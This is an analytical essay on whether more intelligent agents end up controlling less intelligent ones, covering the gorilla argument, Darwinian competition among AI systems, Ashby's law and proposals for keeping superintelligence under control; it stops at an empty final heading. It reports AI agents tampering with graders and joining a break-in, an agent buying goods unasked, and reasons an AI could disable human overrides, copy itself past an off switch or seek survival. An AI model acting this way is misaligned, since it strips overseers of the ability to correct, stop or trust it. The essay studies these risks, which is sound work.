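# Does the more intelligent agent end up in control? Intelligence, power and Darwinian competition

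## The claim that the more intelligent party ends up in control

Many warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rest on the claim that when two parties differ in intelligence, the more intelligent one ends up controlling the other. Humans and gorillas are the usual example. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet whether they survive the century depends mostly on what people do about forests and poaching. If companies build machines that surpass humans in intelligence as humans surpass gorillas, the warning goes, the fate of humans will depend on the machines in the same way. A separate argument, based on Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection, reaches a similar conclusion. It holds that AI systems compete with one another and that competition favours the ones that take power from people.

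The claim is more than 160 years old, but for most of that time nobody had to act on it. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks (the technique behind today's AI), told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that nature offers few cases of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he compared human supervision of a more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult, except that the gap could be much wider. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the same event, saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

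Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, and that there was no science behind Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, Hinton replied that he was pointing to a risk and predicting nothing specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. That is a fair defence of acting on a 10% risk, but it gives no reason to think the figure is 10%. The reasons have to come from the claim about intelligence and control.

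Intelligence here means the ability to find actions that achieve goals across many situations. Skill in one domain is not enough. The program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in four games out of five in 2016, as Edoardo Campanella recalled in the Taipei Times in 2024, but it could do nothing except play Go. Power means the ability to bring about the outcomes one wants, whether it comes from skill, money, force, allies, legal standing or any other source. Someone who inherits a fortune gains a lot of power without becoming more intelligent. One agent controls another when it can reliably set, change or stop what the other does, even where the other would otherwise act differently.

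Here, intelligence is a skill, and power is something that skill may or may not bring. Keeping the two separate means that the claim could turn out to be false and that evidence can bear on it. If "intelligent" just meant "good at getting what one wants", the claim would be true by definition.

### From Butler to Hinton

Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier when, in June 1863, Samuel Butler, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, asked what sort of creature would succeed humans as rulers of the earth. Machines, Butler answered. People were building their own successors and giving them a self-regulating power that would be to them "what intellect has been to the human race". Humans would become what horses and dogs are now. Butler expected the machines to be kind masters, since they would need people to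 feed them, mend them and build new ones. (The letter then calls for the immediate destruction of every machine.)

In Butler's letter, machines gain power over people because people spend more and more of their lives tending them, and because people choose which machines to build next by how useful they are. Butler talks a lot about intellect, but no machine in the letter outwits anyone.

Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped to found computer science, gave somewhat different views on whether more intelligent machines would take control in two BBC radio broadcasts in 1951, which Gonçalves (2023) quotes in *Irony with a Point*. In one, Turing supposes that machines come to think better than people, but allows that people might keep them in a subservient position, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". People would still lose their pride, much as they would if the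 pig or the rat overtook them. In the other, the machines soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing's step from intelligence to control also depends on two other advantages, since the machines do not die and they sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Gonçalves reads the broadcasts as satire with a serious point, aimed at intellectuals who guarded their own status and written by a man who thought such machines were possible.

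The philosopher Nick Bostrom later drew the comparison with gorillas in *Superintelligence* (2014). The book also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to win. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage quoted by the Cato Institute's reviewer, Russell notes that the ancestors of gorillas produced the human line about ten million years ago ("accidentally, to be sure"), and that gorillas now have essentially no future beyond what humans "deign to allow". The problem is "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines. Russell treats this as an open question. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he proposes machines that stay uncertain about their true objective and therefore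 defer to people, which would be pointless if greater intelligence always led to control.

Hinton's version is the simplest. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in Stockholm in December 2024, he could think of only one good example of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother. He added that the two differ little in intelligence and that evolution had to put a lot of work into making this possible. He also said it was equally crazy to claim that AI will inevitably take over or that everything will be fine. Four days later, in *Banquet speech*, Hinton (2024) told the Nobel guests that we have no idea whether we can stay in control.

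In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that any smart AI agent will quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Fortune, 2025). This gave AI a motive for taking control. He had earlier cited a mother and her baby as an exception to the claim that the more intelligent party ends up in control. He now proposed the relationship as a remedy, with AI that cares for people as a mother does. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, thought this proposal had no scientific backing.

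In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot* (Withers and Burt, 2025), two Guardian readers disagree that the exceptions are so few. Rachel Withers brings up how much of the world people fail to master, and George Burt brings up slavery and political oppression. Slavery is an awkward case for Hinton because owners were not cleverer than the people they enslaved. Weapons, the law and each other's support were enough for them to keep millions of people under control for generations.

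### The gorilla argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Humans decide the fate of other species.
2. They do so because they are more intelligent than those species.
3. AI will be more intelligent than humans.
4. What has held between humans and other species will hold between AI and humans.
5. So AI will decide the fate of humans.

This claim is stronger than Hinton's observation that less intelligent things seldom control more intelligent ones. Even if he is right, it does not follow that more intelligent things usually control less intelligent ones, because in most pairs neither controls the other. A dolphin is more intelligent than a herring gull, for example, but does not control it. Hinton's observation implies, at most, that people would struggle to control a more intelligent AI. That is alarming, but an AI that nobody controls would not necessarily decide what happens to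 everyone. The argument reaches that further conclusion only through premises 1 and 2.

Premise 1 is true of gorillas but much less true of rats, mosquitoes and bacteria, which people have tried hard to eliminate. Premise 2 is a claim about causes, and Campanella's description of humans as physically inferior to gorillas but intellectually superior makes intelligence look like the obvious cause. But humans also differ from gorillas in their numbers, hands and inherited know-how. If one of those explains humans' control over gorillas, then being more intelligent than humans would not by itself give an AI the same control over us.

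Premise 3 used to seem the most remote. Turing placed the event, if it came at all, "within the next millennium". In December 2024 Hinton gave even odds that AI smarter than people would arrive in four to 19 years. In a November 2026 PBS interview, published in Chinese as 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), he said that people inside the big technology companies now worry about superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) arriving within the next few years.

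The behavior of AI systems in 2026 makes that easier to believe. In September OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. In an OpenAI test of its systems' capabilities that year, some 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), a study by two finance researchers at MIT, cites both episodes. As of December 2026, premise 3 is a serious forecast about the next few years.

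Premise 4 is an analogy, and its obvious weakness is that gorillas did not build humans, as Russell acknowledges with the word "accidentally". People choose what data an AI learns from and which versions to keep, and for now they can switch it off. Gorillas had none of these advantages over early humans.

Hinton has a partial reply. In the Stockholm interview he says that nobody programs the behaviour of a neural network. People write the procedure by which it learns, the network extracts structure from the data, and the builders do not know exactly how the result will work. Their influence resembles a parent's, in that they can reward, punish and, above all, set an example. Hinton complains that companies let chatbots learn from everything they can get, including the diaries of serial killers. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that building a thing guarantees control over it, but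 the analogy with gorillas still fails, because a parent has far more influence over a child than gorillas ever had over humans.

According to Campanella, Russell worries that past some threshold an AI will already have prepared for any attempt to switch it off, and that people would not know where the threshold lay or when an AI might cross it. That may be true, but an AI prepares for this only if it has some reason to stay on, and we cannot infer which goals an AI has from its greater skill at reaching them.

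### Means and motives

Hinton made the same point in Toronto when he said that being intelligent and "wanting what we want" are two very different things. If the gorilla argument's premises hold, AI will be able to determine what happens to people. Whether it will use that ability against them depends on its motives, which the argument's five steps don't address.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (x-risk is short for existential risk), sets out the fuller case for catastrophe in three stages. First, superhuman AI systems are likely to pursue goals. Second, the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Third, such systems could take control of the future from humans, either by destroying humanity quickly or by gradually accumulating power and resources, which would be easier for them because they are so much more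 intelligent. The gorilla argument addresses only the third stage.

Grace doubts all three. One of her examples is an AI that works to make Walmart as profitable as possible. It forecasts, plans and thinks about its comparative advantage, but it does not build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because it behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable rather than something that would remake the universe to do so. Such a system could be far better at business than any human executive without aiming to take away anyone's freedom.

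One possible source of a motive for taking power is Hinton's two subgoals, survival and control. Whatever an agent's goal, it is more likely to achieve it if it still exists and has more control, so a smart enough agent works out that it should seek both. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, made a similar argument in 2008. Because this motive comes from the agent's own reasoning, it becomes more plausible as intelligence increases.

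The Darwinian argument is instead that competition among AI developers, and among the systems themselves, selects for AIs that take power, including power that people now hold. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, developed this argument at length in 2023.

Natural selection is the change that occurs in a population because its heritable variants differ in how many copies they leave. The fitness of a variant is the number of copies it can expect to leave in a given environment. Suppose two versions of an AI model start out equally common, and each running copy of version A leads on average to three copies in the next generation, against two for version B. The ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 3/2 each generation, so after ten generations it is (3/2)¹⁰, or about 58 to one. This can happen even if no copy of A has the goal of spreading. Fitness also depends on the environment, so the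 trait that made A popular would lower its fitness if regulators withdrew A because of it.

AI systems already meet the conditions for natural selection. Lo and Zhao describe lineages of models (such as a model family and its successors) that reproduce when companies deploy them or train new models on their outputs. Training supplies the variation, and the lineages compete for computing power, capital and attention. None of this requires an intention to reproduce. But selection under these conditions may not favour taking power from people, and in some cases in Lo and Zhao's own model it favours helping them.

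The two arguments can fail separately. An AI might be far more intelligent than any human but have no inclination to rule, in which case people would keep whatever control they chose to exercise. Or selection might produce a lineage with a strong tendency to gather power but too little intelligence to defend it. People would probably notice such a lineage and switch it off, unless they had come to depend on it too much, as Butler thought they already had with the steam engine.

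## What it means for one agent to control another

People who depend on a machine can often still switch it off. Whether this means they control it depends partly on what "control" means. In the sense used so far, control is a capacity, so a prison governor has it even on a quiet night when nobody is trying to leave. It also covers only some behaviour. A landlord, for example, can forbid a tenant to keep a dog but has no say in what the tenant cooks.

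The most important part of the definition is that A must be able to set, change or stop what B does even when B would otherwise act differently. A has control if it could still get its way after B stopped wanting to go along, and only influence if it could not. A doctor who persuades a patient to give up smoking has influence, because the patient can choose to start again.

Biologists use "dominance" to mean winning contests over things like food and mates. A dominant hen eats first, but it does not decide where the other hens go.

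A depends on B when A would be much worse off without B. Dependence can make A's formal control over B useless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the authority to shut down an AI system but have no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards. If stopping a system would do so much harm that nobody would ever do it, the people with the authority to stop it have very little control.

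The power to harm differs from control, although the two are easy to confuse because they often go together. A drunk driver can kill a family without controlling anything they do. A threat turns the power to harm into control only if the victims understand the threat, believe that obeying will prevent the harm and would rather obey. A system under perfect control can still do terrible damage if the wrong person controls it. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger of superintelligence is the raw power it would confer, and that people who find a rogue AI implausible have wrongly dismissed the danger for that reason.

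In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals would not come about anyway. The last condition rules out goals such as making the sun rise. The definition doesn't mention a controlled party, and control over a particular thing is not enough to meet it. A farmer who grows a good harvest but cannot cook it still goes hungry. This is closer to power than to control as defined above, but it captures something the narrower definition misses, which is that people can lose power without anyone taking it. If fake AI-generated evidence overwhelms a court, for example, the court loses some of its ability to decide cases, even though no AI has gained control of it.

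### Babies, flukes, wheat, cats and gorillas

Hinton's one good example of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. When the baby cries at three in the morning, its mother gets up, although she would rather sleep. But if she stopped caring about the baby, its crying would achieve nothing unless a relative or the law stepped in, and it has no other way to get what it wants. So the baby has a great deal of influence over her but very little control. The mother has most of the control, because she decides what the baby eats and where it goes, although she can't reliably make it sleep.

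The baby influences its mother because she is attached to it, not because of its intelligence. This influence isn't control, but it is evidence for something that may matter more: a helpless party can do very well without control if the stronger party cares about it. Whether anyone could build an AI that cares about people in this way is a separate problem.

The lancet liver fluke is a better example of the less intelligent party in control. An ant picks up the fluke's larvae by eating slime left by an infected snail. Most of the larvae settle in the ant's abdomen, but usually one moves to a cluster of nerve cells in its head. When the evening turns cool, the ant climbs a blade of grass, clamps its jaws on the tip and stays there, where a sheep may swallow it and the fluke can mature inside the sheep. If no sheep comes, the ant lets go once the day warms up and returns to its normal life.

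This passes the test, because the fluke's control does not depend on the ant's goodwill. But the control is extremely narrow. The fluke controls one behaviour and could not send the ant to a different field. This ability comes from natural selection rather than intelligence, as a fluke is much simpler than an ant. Over a vast number of generations, the variants that ended up in sheep were the ones that reproduced, so each fluke inherits a way of controlling ants that it could not have worked out itself.

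Wheat has high fitness and humanity depends on it, but each farmer controls the wheat in their own field. Wheat began as a wild grass in the Middle East and now covers more than 200 million hectares, which people clear, weed and water. Billions of people would go hungry without it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in *Sapiens* that wheat domesticated people rather than the other way round. But a farmer who sees a better price for barley can sow barley next year, and wheat cannot prevent this.

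Intelligence explains part of the farmers' control, because they can choose seed and plan for next year. Early farmers probably planned less. Wild wheat drops its grain when ripe, so people who gathered the ears brought home more grain from plants that held on to it. They then sowed some of that grain. Over many generations this changed the plant, whether or not anyone intended it.

A cat's owner decides whether the cat goes outside, whether it has kittens and often when it dies, but cannot reliably make it come when called. The cat can get breakfast by pestering people, though this works only on people who want to keep a cat. The owner's control over the big decisions comes partly from intelligence, since a cat cannot arrange a vet appointment. It also comes from size, from hands that can open doors and from the law, which treats the cat as property.

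Zookeepers control gorillas in the full sense, but people in the forests of central Africa do not decide where wild gorillas sleep or what they eat. They affect gorillas mainly by clearing forest, hunting and setting snares, including snares meant for antelope. Much of this harm is accidental. People can also use their power to protect gorillas. Mountain gorillas have recovered from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000, largely because rangers and vets look after them. So humans have a great deal of power over whether wild gorillas survive, but control hardly anything that a wild gorilla does. Intelligence must be part of the explanation for this power, since gorillas do not make chainsaws or national parks, but an individual's intelligence is not enough, since most humans could not make a chainsaw on their own.

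The gorilla argument therefore requires only that an AI determine what happens to people, which it could do without controlling their actions.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The liver fluke exerts control with a single trick. The nearest thing to a general rule about how much a controller needs is the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of different possibilities. W. Ross Ashby named the law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He was a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of regulation and communication in animals and machines.

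Suppose a gardener wants to keep a greenhouse at one temperature. There are eight kinds of day, which would leave the greenhouse at 20 to 27 degrees, one degree apart. The gardener has a fan that is either off or on, and running it lowers the temperature by four degrees. The best plan is to run the fan only on the four warmer kinds of day. The greenhouse then ends up at 20, 21, 22 or 23 degrees.

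That is four outcomes, and no plan gives fewer. With eight kinds of day and two settings, the gardener must use at least one setting on four or more kinds of day, and a single setting gives a different temperature on each kind. A fan with four suitable speeds would reduce the outcomes to two, and reducing them to one takes eight speeds.

In general, if there are r disturbances and c responses, and each response maps different disturbances to different outcomes, then the controller cannot get the number of outcomes below r/c. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

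V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

The greenhouse has 3 bits of disturbance and 1 bit of response, which leaves at least 2 bits, or four outcomes. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* also subtracts a term, K, for buffering, which is anything that passively absorbs disturbances before the controller must respond. If blinds made the eight kinds of day affect the greenhouse in only four ways, K would be 1 bit, and the two-setting fan could limit the greenhouse to two temperatures.

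The inequality depends only on how many responses a controller has that affect the outcome in question, not on how intelligent the controller is. So the fact that a system is more intelligent than people, and can do more things than they can respond to, does not prove that they cannot control it. A chess grandmaster running the greenhouse would still have a fan with two settings. Intelligence helps a controller choose the right setting, and it may help with inventing a better fan, but an unintelligent controller with eight fan speeds and a lookup table will do better than a highly intelligent one with two speeds.

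Besides having the right response available, a controller has to detect the disturbance in time and use that response. Chin and colleagues distinguish the variety a system has from the variety it exercises. For example, a powerful heater exercises less variety than it has if its owners have set it never to run at full power. Chin and colleagues also point out that speed matters, because a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year is useless however strong the boiler is.

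The condition that each response maps different disturbances to different outcomes is false for an off switch. A circuit breaker cuts the current whether the fault is in the kettle or the toaster, so one response is enough for any number of faults. People would therefore need an enormous number of responses to choose every sentence an AI writes, but they might need only one to stop it, plus some way of telling when to use it.

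This works only as long as the switch has the same effect every time. If an AI can copy itself to another computer, cutting the power won't always stop it, and one response is no longer enough. The AI's intelligence matters a lot here because it may help it find a way around the switch, though Ashby's law gives no reason to think that it will succeed.

### Aguirre's "control inversion"

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he says that meaningful human control of an AI system requires people to be able to understand it, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that people could not do this with a superintelligence, and that AI will increasingly absorb power, whereas a tool grants it to its user. If so, whoever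 built the first superintelligence would gain very little, because they would not control it for long.

Four of the five properties are ways of setting, changing or stopping what a system does. The fifth, understanding the system, usually helps people do these things but is sometimes unnecessary, as with the circuit breaker. Requiring all five is therefore stricter than requiring control. People who could not understand a superintelligence would fail Aguirre's test, but they might still be able to turn it off.

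His case rests partly on the claim that control is inherently adversarial. He says it puts people in conflict with something faster, more strategic and more capable, which he calls "a losing proposition regardless of initial constraints". Aaron Clark (2026) gives a good argument for part of this in *The Veto Variable*, which considers an AI that takes its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. Suppose the AI expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if people leave it alone and none if they override it, and it estimates a 2% chance of an override. Its expected achievement is 98 units, so it gains by removing people's ability to override it whenever doing so uses up less than two units. That holds whether the goal is to make money or to cure malaria.

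Aaron Clark argues that an AI that wants people to flourish has no reason to kill them, but may still have a reason to make sure they never use their veto, which would leave them with only formal authority.

The incentive reverses, however, if the AI is unsure what its goal should be. An override then gives it useful information, as a passenger shouting "stop" does for a driver, and it does better on average by deferring. This is the idea behind Russell's proposal for machines that stay uncertain about their objective. It works only if the AI's uncertainty is well calibrated and the people are reasonably rational, and it is an open question how common such AIs and such people will be. So conflict over control depends on the agents' motives and isn't inherent in control. Aguirre is right, though, that influence counts as control only if it would survive a conflict.

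"Regardless of initial constraints" is too strong, because prisons hold many people who are cleverer than their guards. The gap in intelligence between a guard and a clever prisoner is tiny compared with the one Aguirre has in mind, so this does not refute him. But it does show that constraints affect who is in control, so a proof that none could hold a superintelligence would have to consider the constraints themselves.

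Aguirre also argues that control would fail even if the AI wanted what people want, because the two would differ so much in speed, complexity and depth of thought. He compares people to a chief executive who experiences time at 1/50th of the rate of the company, so that one night's sleep lasts nearly 17 days for everybody else. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, describes what happens next in his newsletter *Import AI 435* (2025). The staff mean well but cannot wait for approval, so they find ways around the executive and transfer more and more decisions to themselves. Clark finds this quite persuasive.

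An executive much slower than an agent could not control it by reviewing its decisions one at a time. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the same difficulty with current systems, which can act at superhuman speed and in groups. Emergency switches and rollbacks may not help either, since some actions are irreversible. But the executive could still set limits in advance. In a case described in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a user asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen. If the agent had only been able to report what it found, it would have produced a list instead, and nobody would have needed to act quickly or understand how it chose the eggs. The same study distinguishes limiting an agent in advance, stopping it midway and reversing what it has done. It finds that users who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation, through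 a second device, an administrator or, in one case, the police.

Limits of this kind can also take away some of the advantage of speed. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that make discoveries by testing one idea after another. A highly intelligent agent identified the best available idea 90% of the time, an ordinary one did so 10% of the time, and otherwise both guessed. If a fraction r of the ideas are any good, an agent with skill β picks a good one with probability

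β + (1 − β)r

The more intelligent agent finds good ideas up to nine times as fast as the ordinary agent when such ideas are very rare, but it has hardly any advantage when most ideas are good. In a purely digital setting, it finished 8.6 times as fast. When ten of the hundred possible steps required slow outside authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times as fast, because both agents spent so much of their time waiting.

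I would not rely on these numbers, because in Luuk's model intelligence only helps an agent choose from a list of ideas, and no agent can make a test faster or get round the authorisation. Aguirre expects a superintelligence to do both. The simulation does show that speed helps an agent less if it really has to wait for slow people.

Another objection is that control is meaningless when people cannot understand what they are controlling. Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary* (2025), an essay on Aguirre's website, asks how we can control something that "we can neither understand nor predict". Farmers do this with bulls by using fences. The farmer only needs to know that the bull can't open the gate, but nobody yet knows a comparable fact about a superintelligence. If people approve plans they cannot judge, however, their approval is only a formality. The objection is therefore strong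 against putting a human in charge of each decision, but weaker against limits and switches.

Aguirre's remaining argument is that even workable controls will go unused, because companies and countries are racing each other, delegating to AI saves money, and systems may spread on their own. This seems to me the most convincing of the three arguments, and it does not require superintelligence. The slow executive's company has a strong reason to drop the approval step if its rivals have dropped theirs. Butler had much the same worry about steam engines. But this is a forecast about choices, and people could choose otherwise. The essay on Aguirre's website proposes hard legal caps on the computing power used for AI, which would make little sense if the race were unstoppable. *Control Inversion* allows that engineers might be able to build a controlled superintelligence by using formally verified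 systems (software with mathematical proofs of how it behaves) and expanding the systems' abilities gradually, but adds that this would mean reversing nearly all current priorities.

### Governing something much more capable

Institutions already give voters at least some control over officials, and owners at least some control over managers, even though the officials and managers know more. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks which of the principles behind these arrangements would still hold if a superintelligence governed. In Rost's scenario, the system has a limited constitutional role, people can override it, and its mandate expires unless they renew it. Rost also assumes that the system is trying to do its job, so any failures do not come from bad motives.

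| Principle | What it requires | Effect of a very large gap | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can follow the reasons for decisions | The reasoning may be beyond any human | Needs new theory |
| Accountability | Overseers can inspect, question and punish | They cannot judge the answers or rely on the penalties | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the system or shut it down | It may be able to resist | Depends on technical progress |
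| Non-domination | People can contest its power to interfere with them | It always has the capacity to interfere | Needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Higher levels act only where lower ones cannot | It does nearly everything better, so its remit keeps growing | Better institutions may help |
| Resilience | One failure does not bring down the rest | Everything depends on a single system | Better institutions may help |

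Central banks show how the principles work when the gap is modest. Legislators know less about monetary policy than the bankers do, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and appoint somebody else. If the bank explains itself badly, the other two checks still work. Rost adds to Aguirre's argument by arguing that with a very large gap the checks would fail together, since each relies on overseers who can judge for themselves how the system is doing. Adding more checks would not help much if they all had this weakness.

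Rost, however, is less pessimistic than Aguirre about shutdown. A superintelligence might accept correction because it values doing so, or because its design makes resistance impossible. It might also conclude on its own that it governs better if people trust it. The Roman dictator Cincinnatus took full power in 458 BC, dealt with the military crisis in 16 days and resigned. But the people around him expected him to resign and could make trouble for him if he did not. Emergency powers have often outlasted the emergency where such pressure was weaker.

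One objection is that the answer was fixed in advance, since principles designed for people who can understand one another are bound to fail for a ruler that nobody can understand. Rost replies that the same principles give mixed results for existing institutions, so not everything fails them. I don't think this quite meets the objection. Rost counts a gap as "radical" when the overseers can no longer judge the system well enough for the usual mechanisms to work, so the failure of those mechanisms follows from the definition. How large a gap in intelligence would do this is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies with the task, since it is much easier to check whether a bridge is standing than whether a foreign policy was wise.

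### Takeover and disempowerment

Rost's superintelligence never seizes anything, yet people could end up with little say over how they live. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes between the two concepts in its title. In an AI takeover, AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. Human disempowerment, the loss of power by humans, can also happen in other ways. A small group of people might use AI to take power from everyone else, or the world might become too complicated for people to shape.

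Bales also asks whether a gain in power for AI must be a loss for people. The answer depends on the kind of power. Power over someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, which is close to control. Power to do things is the ability to carry out a wide range of actions, and one party can gain it without anyone losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and influential, and patients gain too. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is that power is useful for almost any goal. That argument concerns power to do things, so it does not show that AI systems will seek power over people or that people will have less power.

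That step requires further claims. An AI might want power over people so that it can use their labour or stop them from interfering. Bales points out that these reasons apply only to AIs within a certain range of ability. An AI below that range could not rule people, and one above it would not need their labour or have anything to fear from them. Even within the range, trade may take fewer resources and carry less risk than force, as it often does between countries. Bales thinks it is unsettled whether such a range exists.

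An AI far above the range could still do immense damage without giving any orders if its goals had no limits in time or scale, because it might take the land and energy that people live on. For this reason Bales divides disempowerment into three kinds. Domination is illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a good life, including getting food and shelter. Disenfranchisement is the loss of influence over where civilisation goes. One kind can occur without another. If AI systems ran the rest of the galaxy and left the Earth to humans, people might live well and still have no say in most of what happened.

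Wild gorillas have lost forest to people who have never seen a gorilla and want nothing from one. If AI came to relate to humans as humans relate to wild gorillas, "incapacitation" would describe the danger better than "domination".

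## Why humans dominate other species

Most large wild mammals have fared as gorillas have. Humans make up 36% of the weight of all mammals, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals on land and at sea only 5%, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). Farmed pigs weigh as much as all whales, seals and dolphins combined. The wild figure is uncertain because researchers have global population counts for only about 6% of land mammal species and estimate the rest with a statistical model, but the true share is almost certainly well under 10%.

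Cattle make up 38% of the total weight, slightly more than humans, yet they control nothing, so weight alone does not give a species power. The figures support premise 1 of the gorilla argument because people decide how many cattle there are and which forests to clear for them.

The premise that humans dominate other species is much weaker outside the mammals. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that the world's bacteria contain more than a thousand times as much carbon as its people. Humans have deliberately wiped out only two infectious diseases, smallpox and a cattle disease called rinderpest. The World Health Organization set out to eradicate malaria in 1955 and gave up on eradicating it worldwide in 1969. Malaria still kills around 600,000 people a year. Cotton farmers in the American South kept spraying a weed called Palmer amaranth with the weedkiller glyphosate,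 and eventually some plants survived it. One plant can drop several hundred thousand seeds, so the survivors soon filled the fields.

These organisms resist humans through rapid evolution rather than intelligence. A pesticide kills most of a population, the few resistant individuals leave nearly all the offspring, and after some years the pesticide stops working. Gorillas cannot respond like this because a female has a baby only every four to six years, and humans breed almost as slowly. So the success of mosquitoes is not much comfort to people worried about AI. If anything, an AI system is more like a mosquito in this respect, since a company can copy it in minutes.

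### Clever individuals or inherited know-how

Premise 2 holds that humans dominate because they are more intelligent. Recent history fits this poorly. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together. *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (Weizmann Institute of Science, 2025) puts humans and their domesticated mammals at about 1,100 million tonnes today and wild mammals at 60 million. The old figures rest on limited data, but the ratio seems to have risen from about 1:1 to about 18:1 in 170 years. People in 1850 had much the same brains as people today, but they lacked synthetic fertiliser, modern crop varieties and diesel engines.

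Individual brainpower might still explain how humans got ahead of the other apes, since human brains are about three times as large. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tasks involved the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward while the experimenter moved it, or pulling in a reward with a stick. Others were social, such as copying a solution or working out what someone was trying to do.

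On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and orangutans got 59%. Chimpanzees beat the children at using the stick and at adding up quantities. On the social tasks, the children got 74% right and the apes only 33% to 36%. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better at everything.

The children may have had an unfair advantage because the experimenter was human. Tomasello and Moll (2010) answer that in earlier research on many of these tasks, apes did no worse with a human than with another ape, and add that the children were, if anything, the shyest of the three groups. Their paper, *The Gap is Social*, attributes the results to people pooling their brainpower and passing on what they work out, so each generation starts where the last one stopped. They expect that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would think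 much like an ape.

Nobody can run that experiment, and the tests support the prediction only in part. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and children of that age would have done far better than toddlers on the physical tasks. The study doesn't show how much of that improvement comes from culture and how much from brain growth. Learning from other people also takes mental ability, and an ape living on a university campus would not learn chemistry. So intelligence is still part of the explanation, but largely because it lets people learn what others have already found out.

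Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, applies this to whole populations in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his cases is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate cakes made from a fern called nardoo. Burke and Wills learned to gather and grind it but missed steps that make it safe. They wasted away while eating large amounts of it, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers were intelligent and had a strong motive to solve the problem, but they had only weeks to work out a method the Yandruwandha had developed over many generations.

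Henrich also has a thought experiment about two imaginary peoples. A Genius has a 1 in 10 chance of coming up with a certain invention in a lifetime, but has only one friend to learn from. A Butterfly has a 1 in 1,000 chance and ten friends. Anyone whose friend has the invention manages to copy it half the time. If a is the chance of inventing it alone and k is the number of friends, the share p of people who end up with the invention settles where

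p = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − p/2)ᵏ

For the Geniuses that is 18%. For the Butterflies it is 99.9%, although they are a hundred times less inventive.

Small populations can also lose skills, according to a model that Henrich published in 2004. Suppose each learner copies the most skilled person among N people. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, and copies vary by an amount β, so that now and then a learner does better than the teacher. The average skill then changes in each generation by

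−α + β(ln N + 0.58)

If α is seven times β, a population needs about 600 people to keep the skill from declining. If the skill is a little harder to copy, so that α is eight times β, it needs about 1,700. Henrich used this to explain why the people of Tasmania stopped making bone tools and catching fish in the millennia after rising seas cut them off from Australia. His explanation is controversial, and Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected in 2016 that population size explains the toolkits of hunter-gatherers poorly. The Tasmanians may also have stopped fishing because they had better food. The general point that technology builds up through copying does not depend on his explanation of Tasmania.

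### AIs that copy each other

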